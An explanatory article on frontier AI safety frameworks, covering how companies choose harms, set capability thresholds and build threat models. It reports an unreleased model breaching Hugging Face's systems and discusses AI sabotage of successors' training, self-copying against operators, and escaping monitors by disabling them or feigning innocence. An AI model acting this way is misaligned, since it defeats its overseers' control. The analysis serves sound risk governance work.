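# How AI companies try to anticipate harms from advanced AI systems

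## What the frameworks are and where they came from

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will find, judge and reduce the most severe risks its most capable models could pose. "Frontier" refers to the few most capable models at a given time. Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and several smaller developers have each published one. The frameworks mostly address harms that have not yet occurred on the scale the companies fear, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a chatbot's help or an AI system that its operators can no longer shut down.

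Aircraft makers can study decades of accident records, but AI developers have almost no comparable record for these risks. Experience with earlier models is only a partial guide, because a new model may be able to do things that no earlier one could. The frameworks therefore focus on abilities. The company describes in advance what a model would have to be able to do to become dangerous, tests new models for signs of that ability, and states which protections it wants in place before a model has it. This works only if the company has guessed the dangerous abilities correctly and can detect them in testing, and neither is assured. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will settle whether a model has passed a risk threshold.

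### From one proposal to twelve policies

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, introduced the idea in 2023. It proposed that companies make conditional commitments. If a model reaches a specified level of ability, the company must already have certain protections in place. If the protections are not ready, the company must hold the model back or stop developing it until they are. Someone who thinks dangerous models are decades away can make the same commitment as someone who expects them next year, because it requires little until a model reaches that level. The commitment is hardest to keep once that happens.

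Anthropic was the first to act on the idea, publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. A later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), restates the original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk below acceptable levels. OpenAI followed with a first draft of its own on December 18, 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) commits the company to forecasting catastrophic risks as well as tracking and evaluating them. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

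That same month, the practice spread well beyond the companies that had started it. At the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and developers, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish policies of this kind. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published such policies by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

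The twelve documents vary in what they cover. METR found that all of them describe protections for released models, internal or external oversight, and a plan for updates. Only nine define capability thresholds, and seven discuss how to make sure that tests reveal everything a model can do. Only eight state conditions under which the company would halt development, although a promise to do so was an essential part of METR's original proposal. Cohere and NVIDIA give much of their attention to more ordinary harms, such as insecure code or unlawful discrimination. METR made this count before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

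Companies have revised their frameworks often, partly because early commitments turned out to be hard to keep as written. Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes (Anthropic, 2026), and the entry for October 2024 reviews the first year. The company had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The first policy had also called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin in scale between the model under test and one that might be dangerous. Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It thought the risk was minimal at the time because abilities were improving smoothly, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

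Google DeepMind's revisions have mostly widened the scope of its framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third edition that covers models capable of large-scale manipulation and deals more fully with models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct them or shut them down. In April 2026 the company added a lower set of warning levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, to spot less extreme risks sooner.

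### The common sequence and its terms

The companies' frameworks use different terms but follow much the same steps in the same order. A company chooses which harms to prepare for, works out how each could come about, sets the level of ability at which it will act, tests its models against that level, builds safeguards, decides whether to proceed, and reports what it found. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* groups these steps into three stages: anticipate, evaluate and mitigate, and decide. Early on, Meta's staff compare a planned model with a "reference class" of similar models and hold workshops with specialists to look for catastrophic outcomes not yet listed. Testers then typically examine a version of the model without its safety measures, and two officers, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, use the results to assign it a risk level. After engineers add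 safeguards, the company judges how much risk remains. One of the two officers then approves the model, requires further safeguards, or asks for more tests. Meta publishes its findings in what it calls a preparedness report.

A *threat model* is a specific account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what the AI system would contribute. For biological weapons, it might describe a person with some technical training who wants to make a known pathogen and uses a chatbot to get past the practical failures that normally stop amateurs. A general claim such as "AI might help terrorists" is too vague to be a threat model. The company uses the threat model to set a *capability threshold*, a described level of ability at which it says it needs stronger safeguards or a new argument for safety. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating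 known biological or chemical threats.

"Meaningful help" is measured as *uplift*, which is how much more likely or more able someone is to cause harm with the model than with a stated baseline of other tools. For this threshold, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Because that baseline is fixed and predates modern chatbots, all the help a new model gives counts towards the threshold. If the baseline were the rival models on sale today, the same model might seem to add almost nothing, even if all of them together had made the attack much easier.

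*Residual risk* is the risk that remains with a company's safeguards in place. A model can be well past a capability threshold and still pose little residual risk if the safeguards reliably keep dangerous help from people who would misuse it. The frameworks therefore allow companies to go ahead with models that have dangerous abilities, as long as the protection is adequate. Much then depends on how a company shows that it is.

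Companies increasingly do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The nuclear and railway industries have long used such arguments. Flynn and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind requires a safety case review before the public launch of any model that reaches a relevant threshold. In 2025 the company extended the practice to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI adopted the method later, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes. It also describes how OpenAI tightened its rules after July 2026, when one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

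Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of the form. Its part on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, and that severe and pervasive misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely. If such hidden misalignment did exist, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its measures would prevent a catastrophe. Another claim is that the threat modelling itself is sufficient, which is necessary because a sound argument against every listed danger proves little if the list is wrong. Anthropic also describes ways the case could fail. For example, models may recognise tests as tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities may change suddenly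 with scale.

### One document for the company, one for the law

The frameworks were voluntary for about two years. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one. The framework must describe how the developer defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses whether a model has reached them. It must also cover safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, the response to serious incidents, internal governance, and the risks from models used only in-house. Violating a framework published under the statute is illegal, so companies now face more than the embarrassment of breaking a voluntary policy.

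New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. It closely resembles California's law. Large developers must publish a framework for managing severe risks, and they must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

In the European Union, developers can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. According to the passage that METR reproduces, signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability for each "systemic risk", the EU's term for the gravest category. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached, so a developer whose model has reached every existing tier must define a higher one. This comes closer than any other legal requirement to making developers anticipate harms.

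OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to regulation by keeping the documents that cover their legal duties separate from their own safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, and said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal duties that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy or differ from it.

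The companies give sensible reasons for this. One is that the law and the companies define catastrophe differently. In its legal document, OpenAI counts as catastrophic any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for far larger events, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and declines to adopt any statutory definition. The laws also apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, while OpenAI wants its own framework to apply regardless of that threshold. Anthropic also wants to keep its policy focused on its most central measures rather than stretch it to address every obligation.

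Companies may have another motive for writing a separate legal document, though this is an inference from the wording of the statute. A company that puts an ambitious goal into a document it must legally comply with becomes answerable for missing that goal. With a separate legal document, it can promise regulators what it is sure it can deliver and keep its more experimental commitments elsewhere. This could be good for candour, since companies may aim higher where failure carries no penalty, but regulators may be unable to enforce the most demanding promises.

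The split has also led to a difference in substance. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's own framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. The legal document adds harmful manipulation, including election interference, and treats loss of control as a separate category. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and has so far set no detailed tiers for it.

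The legal document is more specific about upkeep and responsibility. OpenAI's American operating company is responsible for compliance in California, and its Irish subsidiary for compliance in the EU. OpenAI commits to reassessing the document at least once a year and publishing an explanation of any material change within 30 days. When it accepts the risk from a model, it must record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

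Some in the industry want the law to require more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), puts risk assessment requirements first among five principles for legislation. The others are testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the overall pace of development.

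### The latest editions

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so the version's date matters when citing a commitment. The table gives the latest known version of each main document.

| Company | Document | Latest known edition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 15, 2025; rewrite announced August 18, 2026 |
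| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Version 2, successor to the Frontier AI Framework |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of these frameworks. It has two alarm levels, High and Critical, and OpenAI reserves Critical for abilities that could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company decided to rewrite the framework, which dates mostly from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Two weeks after that announcement, and less than three years after the framework's first draft, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under the existing framework.

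## Choosing which future harms to prepare for

No company can test a model for every way it might hurt people, so each framework begins with a short list of harms. A harm missing from the list has no capability threshold, is not regularly tested for, and is not grounds for delaying a release under the framework. Meta and OpenAI have published their criteria for choosing harms. Meta's came first, and OpenAI says it drew partly on them.

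### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI starts with a broad risk assessment, using its own research and advice from academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government. When the assessment points to a real risk of severe harm, the company checks whether the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. If the risk meets all five criteria, OpenAI makes the underlying ability a "Tracked Category", measures it for every major release and prepares safeguards for it. Abilities that don't meet all five may go on a secondary list for further research.

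OpenAI considers a risk *plausible* if it can identify a chain of causes that leads from the model's ability to the harm. The risk of an amateur making a known pathogen with a chatbot's help qualifies, because specialists can write down the steps. For a general fear that very capable models will end in disaster to qualify, someone would have to explain how that could happen. The harm's probability matters little to this test. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body to which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon belong. Its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) accepts that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely to occur, but warns developers against becoming too speculative, because they have little evidence. Meta is stricter and wants at least one scenario that it can simulate, though it concedes that it cannot claim to have thought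 of every scenario.

*Measurable* means that OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for harm. Biological weapons qualify because specialists can write questions about each stage of making one, from idea to release, and score a model's answers. The criterion excludes several abilities that OpenAI worries about but cannot yet test rigorously, such as a model copying itself and keeping itself running against its operators' wishes.

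OpenAI calls a harm *severe* only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This excludes most of the harm that people suffer from AI products today, such as a fraud that ruins one family or a piece of bad medical advice. OpenAI says that its other safety work deals with smaller harms, and that it set this threshold high on purpose so that the worst dangers get attention in proportion to their size.

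The *net new* criterion excludes harms that people could already cause without frontier AI, using tools like those available in 2021. OpenAI applies it to the scale of the harm, the kind of person who causes it and the cost of causing it, so a nerve agent attack by a lone amateur would count as new even though states have made nerve agents for decades. A model adds nothing new if it only repeats what a search engine would have found just as easily. Small additions to risk from many models can compound, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". The 2021 baseline and Meta's comparison with a world without general-purpose AI both guard against this.

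The last criterion, *instantaneous or irremediable*, covers harms that people feel at once and harms that nobody can feasibly repair. An attack that shuts down a power grid is an obvious example of the first kind. OpenAI used the second kind to justify tracking AI self-improvement, arguing that a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration in AI abilities might be impossible to undo. It described the consequences of such an acceleration as hard to predict, so it was evidently willing to include a danger without knowing exactly what the damage would be. The criterion excludes harms that build up slowly enough for a society to notice and correct them.

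Meta's four criteria are almost the same. Meta doesn't separately require that a risk be measurable, but it does require a scenario it can simulate, which has much the same effect.

### How severe is severe enough

The companies agree that a framework should deal only with the most severe harms, but they differ widely on how severe a harm must be to qualify. Anthropic gives no figure for the existential or world-destabilising events it is concerned with, but one of its thresholds covers new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

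OpenAI's legal threshold covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The financial threshold in its own framework is more than a hundred times as high. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Britain's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. Those figures are well above OpenAI's legal thresholds and well below the ones in its own framework.

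Meta lists eight specific outcomes instead of setting a figure. Three concern cyberattacks and fraud, three chemical and biological weapons, and two loss of control. Meta argues that the outcomes people want to prevent change less over time than the abilities of any particular model. But several of its descriptions are vague. The cyber outcomes involve "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", and Meta does not say how many casualties or how much money. One of its scenarios is the wholesale theft of a single company's most valuable intellectual property, which would devastate that company but not destabilise any global system.

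Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a large payments company, which costs businesses $5 billion but kills nobody. This counts under OpenAI's legal definition, and probably under Meta's, but falls far short of the severity threshold in OpenAI's own framework and of Anthropic's idea of a catastrophe. Now suppose criminals use a model to run romance and investment scams that take the same $5 billion from hundreds of thousands of people. Meta lists this kind of mass fraud as a catastrophic outcome. It is doubtful whether the scams meet OpenAI's legal definition, because no single incident comes near $1 billion, but the definition introduces its figures with the word "including", so harms that don't reach them may still count.

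The difference matters little in practice for the attack on the payments company, since OpenAI already tracks cybersecurity on the grounds that the same abilities could cause much greater harm. It matters more for harms like fraud, where even a bad case may stay below the highest bars, so a company with a high bar can leave them out of its framework altogether.

### The resulting lists

The table shows the main risk domains in the latest known edition of each document. Google DeepMind's entries follow the headings of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic's entries are the subjects of the capability thresholds in its recommendations for the industry.

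| Document | Risk domains |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Known chemical and biological weapons; new chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
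| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control |

All five documents cover chemical and biological weapons, and all five deal in some form with AI systems that escape human direction or speed up AI research. The boundaries between domains partly reflect how companies choose to group risks. For example, Google DeepMind merged its previously separate domains for misalignment and automated AI research in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk. The lists differ in substance on manipulation.

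The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons for keeping the lists short. One is that frameworks can require a company to restrict a model or stop developing it, and companies should save such drastic measures for the dangers that warrant them. Risk management in nuclear energy, finance and national security also separates manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. Another reason is that companies have to act in advance against harms that could arrive without adequate warning and could not be reversed, whereas ordinary risk management can often deal with problems as they appear.

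The Forum also argues that governments in different countries generally acknowledge these dangers, while views of other AI risks may vary by culture. This agreement makes a framework easier to apply around the world, and it suits the methods the companies have borrowed from safety engineering. But relying on it favours harms that are politically uncontroversial. Hardly anyone defends a chemical attack, but people disagree sharply about how much automation is too much or which company has too much power. The Forum represents the companies that would have to carry out any additional commitments, so it has an interest in arguing for short lists. It does accept that the public should have a say in how much risk is acceptable.

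### Persuasion

Persuasion is the best-documented case of a harm that a company listed and later removed. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, listed it as a danger to track alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A model at the most serious level could produce content that would convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

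OpenAI said its framework covered risks that met a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It did not go through the five criteria one by one. It added that many of the problems need societal solutions, and pointed to its work on technical standards and state laws that help people tell where content came from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures that would cover persuasion instead: the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of people who misuse them for influence operations.

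On a narrow reading of the criteria, OpenAI has a case for excluding propaganda. Propaganda that swings an election could do great damage without directly killing anyone or costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Its effects usually build up over weeks or months, which gives journalists, rival campaigns and courts some chance to respond. Propaganda is also very old, so anything new about AI propaganda would have to be its scale or low cost.

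The case for dropping persuasion is much weaker for the kind that OpenAI described in 2023. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could presumably talk an engineer into disabling a safety system, or a large crowd into violence. The blogger thezvi makes a similar objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He grants that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility, and he cites the company's old threshold in support. He also reports that an assessment generated by o3, one of OpenAI's own models, called the company's argument coherent but unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject for research. A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence, but the suggestion is sensible. OpenAI had just created a research list for dangers that did not meet all its criteria, and it left persuasion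 off that list too.

Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite, adding a threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour at scale in high-stakes situations (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework*, 2025). Both companies said they were concentrating on the most serious risks, which OpenAI described as the specific risks that matter most and Google DeepMind (2025) as the critical threats that call for the strictest governance. Yet they reached opposite conclusions about manipulation, which suggests that the decision depends heavily on how a company imagines the harm. A company that pictures a troll farm with better software may see manipulation as a matter for content moderators, while one that pictures a model reliably changing people's minds on matters of life and death may see it as a dangerous capability, closer to a weapon.

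OpenAI put manipulation back on its published lists in May 2026, as an exploratory category in its legal framework. It has not said that it changed its mind, and it probably made the change because of a legal duty. OpenAI now gives a different reason for holding back, saying that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand.

Monitoring is a reasonable way to detect influence operations, because they depend on networks of accounts and unfold over time, which a laboratory test of a model would mostly miss. But monitoring can only find manipulation that has already begun, while the frameworks are meant to let companies act before harm occurs. Late discovery may be tolerable for a foreign propaganda campaign, but it might not be for a model that could convince almost anyone.

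The Model Spec is also limited as a substitute. It describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so it cannot show how persuasive a model would be if used by someone who got round those intentions. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, which means that models should help people make their own decisions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

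### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list to its research list in the same revision. A nuclear explosion would clearly cause severe and immediate harm, but it is hard to measure how much a model would contribute to one. OpenAI says that much of the knowledge needed to build a working bomb is classified, so it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also cites physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material and specialised equipment.

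OpenAI's argument about obstacles is stronger than its argument about secrecy. If a would-be bomb maker's main problem is obtaining enriched uranium, a chatbot that explains the physics does not help much, and OpenAI can reasonably give priority to pathogens. The argument about secrecy shows only that OpenAI cannot measure the risk by itself. The company still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons, and it has promised to work with US national security officials on how to assess the risk. Its legal framework covers nuclear and radiological weapons in a general category, but sets tiers of ability only for biological and chemical threats.

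### Harms that are hard to measure

The nuclear case shows how requiring harms to be measurable can favour those that already have good tests. Companies set thresholds and budgets for these harms, and the tests improve. Meanwhile, they put off work on harms that lack tests, even serious ones. Companies have some control over this because they decide which tests to pay for.

There is still a good argument for the requirement. A company can't reliably keep a promise to act at a threshold if it can't tell when a model has reached it. Meta says it chose its criteria so that it could put its framework into practice and base its decisions on evidence. A company that listed every imaginable danger would have many entries it could never act on.

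OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows the risk of waiting for better tests. In 2025 the company had kept "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, off its tracked list because its threat models were not mature enough. It already recognized that this ability could be dangerous when combined with hacking skills, and warned that a model with both might get past the barriers and monitoring meant to contain it. The breach of Hugging Face followed in July 2026. OpenAI did track cybersecurity, so its list covered part of the danger, and closer tracking of autonomy might not have prevented the breach. But a month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company needed a broader approach that would extend beyond its existing framework.

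Meta partly avoids the problem when it deals with loss of control. It watches for failures in two abilities it can observe now, judging a model's safety before release and monitoring the model in use. It does not try to list the catastrophes that an uncontrolled AI system might cause, many of which it considers impossible to foresee. Meta reasons that many of them could happen only if one of these abilities failed first. A company could try the same approach with other harms that are hard to measure, by looking for an earlier step that is easier to observe.

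### Harms that come slowly

None of the five documents has separate domains for lost jobs, concentrated power or weakened institutions. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable explains only some of these omissions.

Mass unemployment caused by AI could easily cost more than hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would be new in scale. It fails OpenAI's criteria mainly because it would probably unfold over years, and governments could reduce the harm through measures such as taxes, benefits and retraining. Concentrated power could qualify as irremediable, because if a small group used AI to gain control of a country, the process might be gradual but the result could be very hard to reverse. It would have more trouble meeting OpenAI's other criteria, since there is no obvious test of a model that would track the danger closely, and a definition of severity based on casualties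 and dollars doesn't cover the loss of political freedom.

Some of the documents come closer to covering these harms. OpenAI's description of harmful manipulation includes campaigns to undermine democratic processes, which is one way to weaken institutions. Anthropic has a threshold for automated research partly because fast progress in fields such as robotics and weapons could upset the global balance of power. But each company has a fairly distinct event in mind, either a coordinated campaign or a rapid shift. A slow decline in the quality of public debate, or a steady transfer of bargaining power from workers to the owners of AI systems, would probably not count.

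The companies say other policies cover the harms that their frameworks leave out. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may develop gradually or be partly repairable. It calls these harms serious and says it deals with them through other safety and integrity processes. Anthropic refers to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its research on AI's effects on society.

Usage policies and research address some harms better than others. A usage policy can forbid election fraud, and a company can close the accounts of customers who attempt it. But an employer that replaces its accountants with an AI system is using the product as intended and breaks no rule. Research can document the effect on accountants, but it doesn't oblige anyone to change course. The frameworks are meant to connect findings about a harm to decisions about a model, which general policies on use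 and research often fail to do.

However, a framework may be the wrong tool for a problem like unemployment. The number of jobs lost will depend on thousands of employers and on government policy, so one company holding back one model would probably change little. That is a good reason to leave the problem to legislation, but a weaker one for saying that company policy covers it.

OpenAI has begun to address the concentration of power more directly. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. They also argue that competition between companies helps prevent a concentration of power. It may well, but it also pressures each company to release its models sooner. The changes that OpenAI plans to make to its own framework, outlined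 in August 2026, focus instead on monitoring, alignment and security, in response to models that break into other people's computers.

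## Working out how a catastrophe could happen

Once a company has decided which harms to prepare for, it has to work out how an AI model could help cause each one. The usual method is threat modelling, which AI developers adapted from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as a shared effort in which companies, academics and outside specialists run workshops, survey experts, study earlier technologies and simulate crises in tabletop exercises. The aim is to produce scenarios detailed enough to show which abilities a company should test for and where safeguards would help most.

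### From the outcome to the obstacle

Meta's scenario for mass fraud is a good example because the crime is familiar. The analyst starts with an outcome, enormous losses from long-running scams in which criminals win their victims' trust before taking their money. The analyst then names an actor, here a scam centre, and lists what the criminals have to do: choose victims, invent believable characters, keep up the conversations, run accounts on several platforms without detection, and move the money past the banks' checks.

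Some of these steps will be easy for an experienced gang, so the analyst looks for the ones that hold it back. Meta points to manual work, since people have to manage the accounts and launder the money. Finally, the analyst asks whether a model could remove that obstacle. A model that ran tens of thousands of realistic accounts with little supervision would remove much of it, but one that only wrote more charming messages might change little if the gang still lacked the staff to use them.

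An invented example shows why the obstacle matters so much. Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed. The attacker has a 90 per cent chance at each of the first four but only a 1 per cent chance at the fifth, so the attack succeeds about 0.7 per cent of the time. A model that made the first four steps certain would raise this only to 1 per cent, while one that raised the chance at the fifth step to 10 per cent would make the attack ten times as likely to succeed. The number of an attack's tasks that a model does well is therefore a poor measure of how much danger it adds.

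Researchers have tried to search for obstacles more systematically. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 cyber incidents. Rodriguez and colleagues counted any step that took at least a tenth of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck, then measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for that step. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate how likely each step is to succeed, because they think this approach works for more kinds of harm.

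The obstacle may also be something a chatbot can't provide. Meta and OpenAI, for example, see getting the materials as the main difficulty in building a nuclear weapon.

Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. Meta publishes the catastrophic outcomes it considers, short scenarios, and examples of the abilities each would require, but it withholds the full list of steps while it considers how to balance openness against security. This is understandable, since a complete threat model for a weapon would partly be a set of instructions. But it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Meta has identified the right obstacle.

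### Starting from outcomes or from abilities

Analysts can also work in the other direction, starting with something a model can do and asking what harm it might lead to. The Frontier Model Forum says good threat modelling usually combines the two approaches.

Meta is the clearest example of starting from outcomes. It names the catastrophes it wants to prevent, maps the routes that could lead to them, and designs tests of how much a model would contribute. Its 2025 framework set a high bar for that contribution. According to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta defined its risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of its scenarios. It argued that starting from outcomes would keep it from spreading its efforts across many risks that its technology might never pose.

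Version 2, from April 2026, mostly replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to". Under Meta's definitions, a model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is a material factor in it, and uniquely enables the outcome if it is an essential controlling factor. Suppose a model greatly helped a gang that could have succeeded without it, but with more effort. Under the old wording, Meta could have argued that the model was not essential. That argument is much harder to make under the new wording.

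Meta kept the older phrase "uniquely enable" only in its definition of Critical, its highest risk level. A model reaches Critical if releasing it could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned setting, or if merely continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario. In the same revision, Meta stopped requiring development to halt at Critical and now allows it to continue with safeguards. More models may therefore reach the upper levels, but with less drastic consequences.

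Starting from outcomes keeps the work focused on real harm, but it can miss outcomes that nobody has thought to list. Meta's first framework, for example, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and the company added loss of control 14 months later. An analyst who started from models' improving ability to write software and run AI experiments might have identified that risk sooner.

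Starting from abilities has the opposite weakness, because a company may measure an ability carefully without knowing how much harm it would lead to. Murray and colleagues argue that such analysis often neglects how attackers behave, which targets they choose and what else they need. It can also miss combinations of abilities that are harmless separately but dangerous together. OpenAI raised a concern of this kind in 2025 about models that combined hacking skill with long-range autonomy.

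Work in China shows that test results can be hard to interpret without a detailed threat model. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) analyses each threat by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the ability that makes it possible. The lab tested 18 models and found none past its "red lines" for intolerable outcomes. For biological and chemical risks, however, it could not rule out that most of the models had passed the lower "yellow line". It said it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to claim more.

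Threat models can also go out of date as the technology changes. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that can read very long documents. An analyst might have assumed that a model could help with a biological weapon only if it had learned the relevant facts in training. That assumption no longer holds once users can give the model many papers to read.

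### When nobody is attacking

Besides misuse by people, Anthropic's policy covers sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, which require quite different threat models. The table summarises Anthropic's public descriptions, though the obstacles it lists are partly inferred from the wording.

| Threat | Who or what acts | Main obstacle today | What AI would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Lack of expertise | Gives them significant help |
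| New chemical or biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | The need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | Takes the specialist's place |
| Sabotage | An AI system that an organisation relies on heavily | Limits on the system's access, independence and ability to deceive | Becomes able to do lasting damage, probably without anyone noticing |
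| Automated research | Possibly nobody with harmful intentions | The speed at which large teams of people can work | Does the teams' work, or greatly speeds it up |

For the two weapons threats, what a company has to test for depends heavily on the choice of actor. A model that explains textbook science clearly might greatly improve an amateur's chances but barely help a team of PhDs. The team is short of rare expertise, so the company has to test for the much more demanding ability to supply it. Anthropic suggests comparing the team's position with what it would be if only the best AI models of 2023 were available.

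To assess the risk of sabotage, analysts have to ask what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do. Companies can safely assume that some people want to commit fraud or build weapons, but it is far from clear that a given AI system would try to undermine its developer. Anthropic considers systems that could do so if something directed them towards that goal, deliberately or by accident. Meta notes that a model able to contribute to a scenario is not necessarily likely to do so, and plans to test for tendencies such as deception.

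The damage would also be less direct. In the case Anthropic considers most relevant in the near term, an AI system inside a major AI company interferes with how its successors are trained and used, or with the evidence about whether they are safe. This could do harm without hurting anyone at the time, by greatly and irreversibly increasing the odds of a later catastrophe. That harm is much harder to trace than money lost to a scam.

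The obstacles to sabotage are mostly under the company's control. It decides how much access to give its AI systems and how closely to check their work, so its threat model has to describe those practices. Meta separates two ways a model could escape monitoring, because they require different defences. The model could disable the monitoring system, which takes technical skill, or behave well enough to look innocent, which takes an understanding of what the monitors are looking for.

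A threat model for sabotage can be too narrow. Google DeepMind based a safety case on the assumption that a model could do severe harm inside the company only if it understood its own situation and could act stealthily. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers looked for routes to harm that needed neither ability. One was ordinary unreliability. In another, staff would rely on AI so heavily that the company's safety systems gradually weakened, leaving gaps for a later model to exploit. If such routes are credible, evidence that a model can't scheme is not enough to establish that it is safe to use.

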